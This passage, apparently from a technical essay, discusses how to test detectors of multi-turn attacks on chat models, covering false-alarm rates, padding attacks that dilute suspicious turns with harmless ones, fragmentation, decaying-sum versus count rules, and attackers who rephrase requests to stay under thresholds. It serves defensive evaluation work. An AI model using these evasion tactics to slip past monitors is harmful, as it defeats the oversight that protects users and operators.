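Padding makes this worse because it removes correct flags and leaves the false ones. If padding cut recall to 10%, about one flag in 1,200 would be correct.

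If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.009% for half its flags to be real. Most test sets are far too small to confirm such a rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on the 10,066 harmless conversations that Corll used, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out anything above 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. The full-log judge that Azarafrooz tested flagged none of 14 ordinary scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

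A low share of real flags matters less if a flag only triggers a closer look. Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones. About 40% of the remaining flags would then be real. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is optimistic, since both could easily flag a violent role-play by mistake.

### A fair test of padding

A fair test would start from one set of attacks and make several versions of each, with 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 harmless turns for every suspicious one. The padding would come before the suspicious turns in some versions and between them in others, because its position affects averages and decaying sums differently. Each version would need harmless conversations of the same length and style for comparison.

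The generator behind the benchmark by Mishra and colleagues could already supply part of this. Its template for fragmentation attacks allows sessions of 8 to 20 turns with 4 to 8 fragments, and puts the harmless turns first. A 20-turn session with four fragments would therefore open with about 16 harmless turns. The released sessions have only eight turns, which leaves little room to vary the padding.

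Testers should set the threshold using separate, real conversations and keep it fixed as the amount of padding changes. Corll describes tuning on one part of the data and testing on a separate 20%, but the headline results include all 588 attacks in the collection. The false alarm limit should apply to whole sessions, because false alarms add up over a long conversation. If no single threshold keeps a rule within the limit at every conversation length, the threshold can vary with the number of turns, as long as it would also do so in the live system.

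A test that labels one suspicious turn among harmless ones as benign, as Corll's does in 60 cases, rewards a detector for ignoring the pattern that padding produces. A test should also label a padded conversation as an attack only if the attack still works, because padding that evades the monitor may also make the model lose track of the earlier fragments and give useless answers.

Finally, every comparison should include a filter with no memory, set to the same false alarm rate per session, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the running score improved detection.

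### Measuring harm before the alarm

A sweep of fixed padding patterns still underestimates an attacker who knows the detector's rule and adjusts the padding to it. If such an attacker can always stay below the threshold, recall is zero at every setting, and neither recall nor AUROC can distinguish a good detector from a bad one.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied this problem for attackers who falsify sensor readings. They measured how much damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time and compared it with the average time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage at the same false alarm rate.

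In experiments on a room-sized water treatment plant, a CUSUM test that used a linear model of the water's acidity caught every attack in a first round. An attacker who knew the detector could still make the water acidic enough to damage the plant without triggering an alarm.

In another experiment, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a lower water level than the real one. A memoryless test compares each reading separately with a prediction, so the attacker can add an error just below the threshold at every step. Against CUSUM, the attacker can use up the threshold once and then add only the baseline amount at each step, just as κ limits a padded attack in a chat. Urbina and colleagues could prevent an overflow with the memoryless test only at thresholds that caused many false alarms, while CUSUM prevented one at a setting that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes. That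 interval is a rough estimate, since eight hours of normal operation would contain only about three such alarms.

In a chat, the equivalent measure is the largest number of useful answers an attacker can get before the alarm within a set number of turns, which anyone can work out for simple rules. The table compares two versions of the invented detector over 100 turns. One uses the decaying sum with a factor of 0.8 and an alarm at 6, and the other raises an alarm at the ninth turn that scores 3 or more. Harmless turns again have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring 3 by mistake, but the table assumes that the attacker's own padding scores 0.

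| Rule | Harmless sessions with a false alarm | Most undetected turns at a score of 3 | Most undetected turns at a score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying sum | about 9% | 31 | 52 |
| Count of hits | 6% | 8 | 100 |

If every useful request scores 3, the count is much better, raising fewer false alarms and allowing about a quarter of the harm. But if the attacker can rephrase the requests to score 2, the count never rises and all 100 get through. A tester who varied only the padding would choose the count and miss this weakness. The test therefore has to let the attacker use milder wording as well as more padding, and the tester has to check whether the milder requests still produce useful answers.

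Some attacks do no harm until one particular answer completes them. Testing a detector against these attacks only requires checking whether the alarm comes before that answer, and the turn labels by Shen and colleagues make this possible. No one can calculate a learned detector's worst case by hand, so a search program has to look for it. The result is a minimum estimate of the possible harm, because a better attacker might do more before the alarm.
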